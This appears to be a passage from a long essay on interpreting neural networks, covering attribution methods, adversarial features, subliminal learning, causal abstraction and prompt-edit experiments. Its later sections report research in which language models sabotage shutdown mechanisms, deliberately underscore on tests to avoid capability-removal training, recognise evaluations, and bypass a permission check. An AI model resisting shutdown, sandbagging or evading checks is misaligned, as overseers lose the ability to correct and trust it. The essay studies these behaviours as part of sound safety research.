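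Staying near real words makes the inputs more like the network's training data, but it does little to help a reader understand them. A path from "good" might pass close to "decent" and then "table", but neither word means a smaller amount of "good". *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also looks for real words near the straight path, and it leaves open how a reader should interpret them. A black square over part of a photograph, by contrast, is easy for people to understand, although the training data may not have included one.

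This problem is easy to miss when a score is printed next to a word. The 0.6609 for "more" in the earlier example is an average of gradients taken mostly at points that don't correspond to any word. A reader can check that the scores add up to the right total and still not know what the network was responding to at those points. Deleting "more" or replacing it with "less" avoids the problem because the reader can read both the original sentence and the changed one.

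### Patterns that people cannot see

Even when people understand the photograph and every change to it, the network may rely on something they do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known evidence for this. They define a feature broadly, as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. If the two classes have labels *y* of 1 and −1, a feature is useful when

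E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

which means that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A faint, fine-grained texture could be useful but not robust. If it is slightly positive in nearly all cat pictures and slightly negative in nearly all dog pictures, it predicts the label well, but a change too small to see can flip its sign.

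To find out whether such features are enough to learn from, the researchers altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled. A picture labelled "cat", for example, might still look exactly like a dog. The researchers trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

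| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new class for every picture of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 percent. When the new class is random, what people see in a picture has almost nothing to do with its label, though a later analysis found that visible features still carry a little information about it. That information can't explain the result in the last row, where every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would give wrong answers on the test, but this one classified 43.7 percent of the photographs correctly.

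The experiment shows that the patterns carry information that networks can learn from, but not how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on them. The patterns came from changes that an ordinary network had responded to, so at least some of that network's behaviour depends on them.

A heat map cannot separate a dog's visible ear from the invisible texture on it, because both occupy the same pixels. A map that highlights the ear shows where the important information is but not what it is, and a viewer will naturally assume that it is the ear. Blacking out those pixels removes both, so it cannot show which one the network relies on. An adversarial example can, because it changes the texture and leaves the ear intact. Varying the input can therefore reveal that a network relies on something invisible, though people still have no name for it.

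Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as networks rely on such features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports. A network may use visible and invisible features together, and an explanation such as "it responds to a fine texture that you cannot see" is meaningful and could be true. Their conclusion is more convincing for explanations that only highlight pixels.

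Not all adversarial examples exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Nakkiran had built some that do not, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Researchers also disagree about how well people can understand the useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as always noise-like and meaningless to people, while *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with meaningful features and may be easier to interpret than they look. If so, a highlighted ear might be a fair description after all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because our eyesight or our ability to combine details across a whole image is limited,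 and raises the question of whether we would use them if we could see them.

### A preference carried by numbers

Numbers are easy to read, but they can carry information that people don't find by reading them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass on a preference to another through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A filter discards anything except numbers and separators. The researchers train a "student" model on what is left (10,000 examples in the 2026 repeat) and then ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

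This result shows that a person can understand every symbol in a training example without understanding what a network can learn from it. It does not show that a finished network's answers depend on hidden messages in its prompts, because the numbers changed the student's weights, and a counterfactual input doesn't change the weights.

The effect is also inconsistent. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a technique called LoRA) but not when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found it typically absent when all the weights could change freely, and stronger when something constrained the training. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it when they trained all the weights of a small model with 160 million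 weights.

Tang and colleagues found that part of the hidden signal was how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They drew random numbers with the same frequencies and trained students on them. These random sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in three versions of the small model, but only 5 to 36 percent in four models from another family. A person could count the numbers but wouldn't connect the counts with an animal.

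In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) turned the signal into words by searching over inputs while keeping the weights fixed. Their program looks for an instruction that makes the model likely to produce the teacher's numbers. It first adjusts 128 artificial embeddings, which need not match any real words. It then prompts the model to write out the instruction it has received, and builds up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the teacher's favourite animal.

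An instruction could fit the numbers well without being readable. Some rival search methods found gibberish that predicted the numbers better than the model's default instruction did. One such text had an error of 0.452, close to the readable text's 0.437 and below the default's 0.516. But it named no animal, and it made the model choose the target animal only 9 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the readable text.

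### Judging an explanation by what people would highlight

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it highlights what a person would consider typical of the class. They wrote that looking at the results is "ultimately the measure" of the method's usefulness, since debugging involves people. The bounding-box test described earlier scores methods by the same standard. But one reason to explain a network is to find out whether it relies on the things people would, and this standard assumes that it does.

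Suppose a network labels a photograph "camera", and researchers accept a map only if it looks right to them:

| | Map highlights the camera | Map highlights the background |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the camera | Accept an accurate map | Reject an inaccurate map |
| Network relies on the background | Accept an inaccurate map | Reject an accurate map |

The test works when the network relies on the camera and fails completely when it relies on the background. Its value depends on the assumption that networks use the distinctions people notice, which the mislabelled pictures put in doubt. Choosing a method by this test could also do harm. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that scores on a medical image could help a doctor learn a network's weaknesses and compensate for them. The scores can't do this if developers chose the method because its results never surprise doctors.

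Later work also relies on people's judgment of what makes sense. Sanyal and Ren reported that users found their explanations more plausible than those from other methods. This is useful to know about a product, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. The 2017 paper that turned to axioms still relies partly on human judgment when it says that plain gradients focus on "irrelevant features" and points to a picture of a fireboat, because the viewer decides what is relevant.

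Besides judging their explanation by eye, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the background around the camera and recorded the score, which did not depend on anyone's view of what should matter. Hase and colleagues extended this approach to sentences, scoring an explanation by how well the chosen words preserved the network's confidence, or how much removing them reduced it. By this standard, none of the established methods they tried, including integrated gradients, consistently beat trying random sets of words and keeping the best, given the same amount of computation. Random search had the advantage of optimising the measure they used, but the established methods still did much worse than people would expect from looking at heat maps.

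### A surprise that was worth investigating

The best answer to the circularity in the 2016 paper comes from an explanation that looked wrong. A chemist would expect carbon atoms with different neighbours to get different scores, but the five carbon atoms described earlier all got the same score. Trusting that expectation would have led the researchers to blame the method, but they examined the network and found that its design caused the identical scores.

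The network was still accurate, and they guessed that this was because an atom's type and bonds already reveal a good deal about its neighbours. For example, they noted that a carbon atom's outgoing double bond always leads to another carbon or an oxygen. A network could then ignore the neighbours and lose little accuracy. They suggested that a model that simply counts atoms might do as well.

The researchers list this kind of correlation as a limitation and call it a "bane" for understanding any machine learning model. They add that the way a network divides weight between correlated features may not make sense to a person. Accurate scores over readable features can therefore still describe a way of working that no reader would recognise. Methods exist for removing correlated features before training, but the researchers did not know how to apply them to images such as photographs, where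 neighbouring pixels nearly always resemble one another.

Their other caveat is that scores cannot represent combinations of features. A reader may understand each feature and still miss the explanation because it lies in the relation between them.

### Grouping features into larger units

If single features mean too little on their own, researchers can combine their scores, for example by adding up pixel scores over a region or atom scores over a functional group. For DNA, *TSPTFBS 2.0* describes TF-MoDISco, a tool that looks for short segments whose letters have unusually high scores. Researchers can then compare these segments with databases of known motifs.

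Because integrated gradients add up to the change in output, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, and grouping can hide positive and negative scores that cancel. In "the shareholders claimed more", the word "shareholders" scored −0.1363 and "claimed" scored 0.1890. Treated as one phrase, they score 0.0527, and a reader would conclude that the phrase hardly mattered. Pairing "claimed" with "more" gives 0.8499. Neither grouping is wrong, but they lead to different explanations of the same prediction, and nothing in the network determines which one to use.

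Matching the groups with a catalogue brings back some of the circularity, because an uncatalogued pattern will have no name, and researchers may overlook it even when the network relies on it heavily.

### Varying whole concepts

Researchers can also choose a meaningful unit first and alter it as a whole, as Liang and colleagues did with their motifs. *Global importance analysis* describes the opposite edit. Its authors embedded a pattern in 1,000 artificial RNA sequences, each 41 letters long, and compared the network's output with and without the pattern. Averaging the differences gives the effect of the pattern across many surroundings:

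effect = average of [*f*(sequence with pattern) − *f*(same sequence without it)]

A biologist can understand both the pattern and the edit, but the result no longer describes one original input. A pattern with a large average effect may do nothing in the original sequence, for example if another motif there already produces the same effect. The average also depends on the artificial surrounding sequences, which the researchers generated in seven different ways.

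Even after naming a concept, a researcher has to choose how to remove it from the input. Liang and colleagues deleted motifs, and also tried shuffling a motif's letters or replacing them with neutral ones. They detected effects from these gentler edits only at motifs where deletion had already shown one. They treat the gentler edits as a check on sensitivity and prefer deletion because it gave the clearest signal. Someone who had started with shuffling might have reported fewer motifs with an effect in the same network.

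The larger drawback is that researchers can test only the concepts they think of, and no list of named concepts would have included the textures in Ilyas and colleagues' pictures.

### Accepting a finding without a story

A researcher can also report what the queries show without explaining it. When Avsec and colleagues changed letters around the leukaemia mutation, they found a second motif near the MYB one that affected the prediction for *TAL1* in the mutated sequence but not in the healthy one. They write that its role is "currently unknown". The finding is still precise, and anyone with access to the network can repeat it.

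Nief and colleagues found a stranger case in Qwen, which they had trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With its usual opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, the model mentioned a wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers about animals. With an instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, created by OpenAI, it did so in 19.9 percent. A person can understand both instructions and how they differ, but has no intuitive reason to expect that changing the names would affect how often the model mentions wolves.

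Accepting findings that look odd keeps the explanation faithful, but it removes a useful check. An implausible result sometimes comes from a mistake in the experiment, and a reader with no expectations cannot notice it. Accepting such findings also limits what the reader can predict. Someone who knows that MYB binds to a motif can predict what other changes to that motif will do, while someone who knows only that the motif matters has to run another query for each change.

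Ilyas and colleagues preferred to change the network by building human assumptions into its training, so that it relies less on patterns people can't see. They showed that ordinary training on pictures restricted to robust features produces a network that small changes to a picture fool much less often. But removing the other features also lowers accuracy on natural photographs. And, as with Counterfactual Training, the explanation applies only to the new network.

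## Explaining a behaviour and explaining a computation

If all five premises hold for a network, queries show which input features change the output, in terms people understand. This is a behavioural explanation, a claim anyone can test by running the network on more inputs. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about the steps inside the network that turn the input into the output, and testing one usually requires using the weights or changing the activations. Sundararajan and colleagues' scores describe only how Inception's output depends on the pixels, although their hope of triggering "all the internal workings" of the network sounds mechanistic.

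### Two ways to add three numbers

A behavioural explanation can be complete while the mechanism remains unknown. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network with three hidden units that adds three whole numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, each from 0 to 9:

unit 1 = *i* + *j*

unit 2 = *i* + *j* + *k*

unit 3 = *k*

output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3

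The network has only 1,000 possible inputs, so a researcher could test every one and confirm that the output is always the sum. That would answer every question about the network's behaviour.

Someone who then recorded the activations would find *i* + *j* in unit 1 and *k* in unit 3. Both units have an output weight of 0, so neither affects the answer. But a probe trained on these activations would recover both quantities perfectly, and someone who looked only at the activations might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

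Changing the output weights to 1, 0 and 1 gives another network, which does add the first two numbers before adding the third. The two networks have the same output and the same hidden activations for every input, so querying them or recording their activations can't distinguish them. Reading the output weights can, and so can copying an activation from one run into another, as in the example of the Louvre and the Colosseum. The table shows what happens when the input is (1, 2, 3) and the copied activation comes from (4, 5, 6).

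| Activation replaced | Output with weights 0, 1, 0 | Output with weights 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Unit 1, from 3 to 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Unit 2, from 6 to 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Unit 3, from 3 to 6 | 6 | 9 |

If a person worked out 1 + 2 and we then replaced the result with 9, they would add 3 and get 12. Only the network with output weights of 1, 0 and 1 does the same.

Geiger and colleagues used this test on a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained several negations and words such as "every" and "some", and the model was right 88 percent of the time. Swapping activations showed that parts of the model played the same roles as steps in the logical procedure that had generated the correct answers. A simpler network, which scored 46 percent, showed no such structure. A match is evidence for a mechanism but doesn't prove that it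 is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms for computing "exclusive or" that both passed perfectly in the same network.

Queries can also provide evidence against a mechanism. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, cite work by McCoy and colleagues in which a language model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. A general procedure should work about equally well for any shift, so the model probably doesn't rely on one, though these queries don't show what it does instead.

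### Why a model misread a function

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search for behavioural explanations. Their program, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a language model and tries to explain it by editing the prompt. They state that they are after claims that such edits can test, not accounts of the model's internal computation. CHIVE works in four steps:

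1. **Sampling.** The program runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screening.** Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
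3. **Investigation.** The investigating model makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, some of them to test rival explanations. After each edit, the program collects new responses and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for each one.
4. **Verification.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the program discards the weakly supported ones.

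A language model's responses vary from run to run, so querying it once before and once after an edit would show little. Repeating each query 30 times gives rates that researchers can compare. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said that it returned 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it did so in 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

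| Edit to the prompt | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
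| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

Renaming either parameter removed most of the errors, so neither name is enough alone. "Upper" and "lower" also caused many errors, which suggests that the errors come from pairs of names that sound like limits. The rest of the script made no difference.

The last row fits less well. CHIVE's report lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to seem helpful, yet asking it to report bugs halved the error rate. The drop was 44 percentage points, above the 30-point threshold used elsewhere for an effect, so the request clearly mattered, whatever the reason. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or to omit important causes, so they base their evaluations only on the measured effects of edits.

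The written explanation's claim that the parameter names "override" Gemma's own correct reasoning also goes beyond behaviour. Gemma's responses visibly work through the arithmetic correctly and then contradict it in the summary, but the edits don't show how the names produce the wrong summary. Gemma might be recalling similar functions whose parameters really are the limits. It might work out the right range internally and then replace it, or never work out the range at all. Renaming the parameters could prevent the error in all of these cases.

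Edits can also correct a model's own account of its behaviour. Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning it attributed this to the programme's popularity. But the programme was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

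### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a model helps to predict what an edit will do. They gave a language model the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The predicting model then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

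- An activation oracle answers questions, in words, about the activations in a stretch of text.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen position.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features from a large catalogue, each with a label.

The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

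| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predicting models, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result for Opus did not change with more requests, other settings or a night of automated prompt search.

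The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but left out the connection between them. The language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The addition network has the same problem, since *i* + *j* can be read from unit 1, but the activation doesn't show whether the output depends on that sum.

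An accurate reading can mislead. When a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Changing a default setting in an unrelated tool eliminated this behaviour, which showed that Gemma had copied the name from that setting. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predicting model wrongly expected that changing the default would have no effect. But on the randomNum error, the autoencoder described a random integer between min and max, which helped the predicting model.

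The researchers point out several limits to this result. One is that the predicting model was allowed to read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The model therefore could not swap activations, which is the test that distinguishes the two addition networks.

The behaviours were also ones that prompt edits could explain. Filters removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur when another agent repeated the edit. The filters were meant to exclude cases such as a story's heroine changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial rewording. The tools gave no benefit on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims either, but it still contains only questions that someone could settle with a query. Researchers most need such tools when no clean edit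 exists, for example to find out whether an unstated suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to hide something. If a model was trained to hide a word, that word may appear in its activations even though it isn't in the prompt, so an investigator only has to notice what doesn't belong. But when Gemma misreads a function, the cause is in the prompt among hundreds of other words, and none of them stands out.

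The test is relevant even to tools meant to reveal a model's internal state, although it rewards them only for predicting behaviour, because claims about internal states often imply something about behaviour. For example, Anthropic has used activation-reading tools to support the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check otherwise, which is a claim about a counterfactual input. They advise treating causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them.

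### Why a model resists shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This could be a sign of self-preservation, or it could have a more ordinary cause. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tests these explanations by editing the instructions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to fetch each of a series of maths problems, then submit all the answers at the end. With the third problem came a message that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. Complying meant using the command anyway, before submitting any answers. The team ran each version 1,000 times:

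| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which the shutdown will wipe | 100% |
| No advance mention, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

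The 7 percent figure makes Gemini look more defiant than it was, because the team counted any other action as non-compliance, including trying to save its work or submit early. The rise from 84 to 100 percent also has two possible causes, because the team made two changes in the same edit. It clarified which instruction took priority, and it told Gemini to keep using the command. Gemini had sometimes stopped using it, apparently believing that this was how to accept the shutdown.

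The team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions, not a "survival drive". When Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 percent of these cases, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The wording that worked for Gemini also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini across 500 runs. The team acknowledges that the models could still have a mild preference for staying on, which this setup is too noisy to measure.

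One reader accepted these results but explained them differently in the comments. The reader argued that almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, so a capable model has a reason to avoid one. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In the reader's view, Gemini's reasoning included that step, but a firm instruction outweighed it. The reader doubted that developers could keep writing a separate instruction for every unwanted action that would help with a task.

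A member of the team replied that the results show at most a narrow form of such reasoning, in which the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would block the task at hand, and that they are not evidence of a general tendency to stay on. The reader thought the distinction unimportant, because a model that worked out the same reason anew in every task would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal. The team member thought it crucial, because if a model takes its goals from the prompt, people can also use the prompt to impose limits that override those goals. They disagreed less about what the queries had shown than about how reassuring it is that the right sentence in the prompt can stop the behaviour.

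A larger study suggests that the sentence is less dependable. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere with it. Ambiguity could explain part of this, because that instruction may still leave it unclear whether the task comes first. Google DeepMind tried clarified prompts from an earlier Palisade follow-up in its own setup and found that they worked less well than its own wording.

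Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is some evidence against the view that models were merely unsure which instruction took priority. If models treat the system prompt as the higher authority, putting the instruction there should have made its priority clearer. But models may instead give more weight to instructions that appear close to the task.

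### Edits that would separate the readings

Three explanations are still possible. The model may be unsure which instruction comes first, it may resist shutdown as a means of finishing the task, or it may prefer to keep running for its own sake. The edits that Google DeepMind tried count against a strong preference of the last kind, but a clear statement of priority would remove resistance under either of the other two. The following edits should do better:

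| Edit | If the model is unsure of priorities | If shutdown obstructs its task | If it prefers to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give shutdown clear priority, then make the unfinished task more and more important | Resistance stays at zero | Resistance returns as the task matters more | Little change as the task matters more |
| Replace shutdown with an event that blocks the task but leaves the model running | Similar resistance | Similar resistance | Less resistance |
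| After the task is finished, tell the model that the shutdown will wipe it, leave it a way to prevent this and give no instruction about shutdown | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance |

The last edit combines features that Google DeepMind tested separately. In the version where shutdown came after the task, the model received an instruction to shut down but no warning that it would lose anything. In the version that mentioned wiping, it received a firm instruction to comply. A model with a weak preference for staying on might obey in both versions.

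Some proposals from the comments would not settle the matter. One was to tell the model that its real goal is to follow the user's intent, without mentioning shutdown. Both sides expected resistance to continue, so that result would favour neither. Another was to replace the maths task with a goal instilled by further training. The team expected stronger resistance in that case, but the training would change the weights, so the experiment would test a different network.

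Each of the edits in the table could fail by changing more than the researcher intended. For example, making a maths quiz extremely important might convince the model that it was being tested, which Gemini already suspected. A related study, *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), shows how hard this is to avoid. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment and lead to training that removes abilities. It could score nearly 100 percent, but in about 60 percent of runs it scored 50 percent or less. The researchers wanted to know whether it was protecting itself or had misunderstood what the user wanted.

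They deleted a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed, made the document longer and moved the passage about consequences to a list of changes at the bottom, with a note that the policy still applied but models would no longer see it. The share of runs with low scores fell from 60.5 to 4.2 percent for R1 and from 31.6 percent to zero for o3. The researchers concluded that misunderstanding fully explained the low scores. But moving the passage may also have made the models pay less attention to the consequences, in which case a model trying to protect itself would have scored well too. One could separate these explanations by keeping the passage where it was and stating plainly that the user wants the highest possible score.

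The companion article, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, calls careful changes to the prompt or its surroundings by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motives. It also notes that it is hard to know what such a change alters. After a reader objected to the conclusion about o3, one of the researchers regretted stating it so strongly. They had been less sure about o3 from the start because they could not see its full reasoning.

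### Following one edit into the network

A prompt edit can also be the starting point for a mechanistic study, as it is in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. Two language models read accounts of moral disputes and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. This lowered accuracy, measured against an online community's verdicts, from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for a Gemma model and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for a DeepSeek model. In a keyword search of 500 responses from each model, only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's acknowledged the user's suggestion.

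So far this is a behavioural finding. To find out where in the network the suggestion has its effect, the researchers took a finished response and ran it through the model twice, once after each version of the prompt. The words of the response were the same both times, but the probabilities that the model gave to each next word differed. The researchers measured the difference at each position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

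Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a word under the two prompts and the sum runs over the likely words. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

They then trained a small additional network to adjust the activations in a middle layer, so that after reading one prompt the model would give the probabilities it normally gives after the other. They used integrated gradients to divide the credit for the improvement among the positions in the text. Much of the credit went to the closing question and, especially in Gemma, to line breaks, indents and punctuation, rather than to the words that carry the argument. In Gemma's texts, 29.5 percent of the four-space indents were among the top 5 percent of positions by credit.

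The additional network might have produced the effect in a way the original model doesn't. The researchers therefore ran the original model again without it, copying activations from the run with one prompt into the run with the other, but only at the question and at the whitespace or punctuation. This removed 16.2 percent of the difference for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek. Copying the same number of activations at random positions consistently removed less, by a factor of about 2 to 8.

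Those positions therefore carry some of the suggestion's influence, which editing prompts could not have established. More than 80 percent of the difference is still unexplained. The experiment also does not show what the activation at an indent represents or how later layers use it, and it covers only one kind of suggestion in one kind of task. The paper presents its findings as a complement to CHIVE's negative result on activation-reading tools. The two are compatible because copying activations is a kind of intervention that Karvonen and colleagues did not allow.

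### Simple methods first

The shutdown experiments needed no access to the network's internals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) takes this as a lesson and recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, such as editing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and moving to a more complex one only if that fails. For Gemini, the team formed a hypothesis by reading the reasoning and tested it by changing the instructions. This worked, so they didn't try a more complex method.

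The team that made this recommendation had tried the alternative, spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It came to think that the autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things in a network, but that other methods were better once researchers knew what they were looking for. It no longer believes that examining a network's internals is inherently more rigorous than observing its behaviour, because either can mislead.

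Karvonen and colleagues tested one defence of the complex tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which a language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a puzzling behaviour, gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Four cases are few, but they suggest that thinking of the right explanation is often easier than finding out which one is right.

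Some simple methods change a network's activations rather than its inputs. When Anthropic tested its model Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but largely because the model had recognised the tests. Since more realistic tests are hard to write, researchers instead subtracted from the activations a direction associated with recognising tests, which they had found using a single pair of prompts. The rate then rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind cites this as a success for simple methods.

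The main objection is that someone can predict what a model does without understanding it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each attempt reveals little, and the overall picture may be wrong. A debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run, can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding helps most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming. It should also be more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give warning before a safety method stops working.

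There is evidence that prediction can improve without insight into the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 examples showing whether edits had changed its behaviour, and it became much better at predicting the effects of new edits. But a Llama model trained on the same examples predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Qwen had apparently learned regularities that any observer could learn, and had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

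A regularity found by varying inputs can fail outside the range of inputs tested. A researcher who had queried the function *g* only along the scaling path would have predicted its output there perfectly, but would have been wrong once the viewfinder was missing. Google DeepMind similarly concedes that resistance to shutdown could return in a modified version of its setup. Its experiments don't show which modifications would bring it back.

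Nobody has an account of the mechanism for a model like Gemini. The circuits that Gao offers as progress come from small models specially trained to be easy to read, and every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests of a mechanistic explanation. A reader replied to Gao that the goal may be unattainable even with unlimited time for each question. To be certain of an answer about one part of a network, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in it overturns that answer. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part circuit for "her" failed on this point in a much smaller model.
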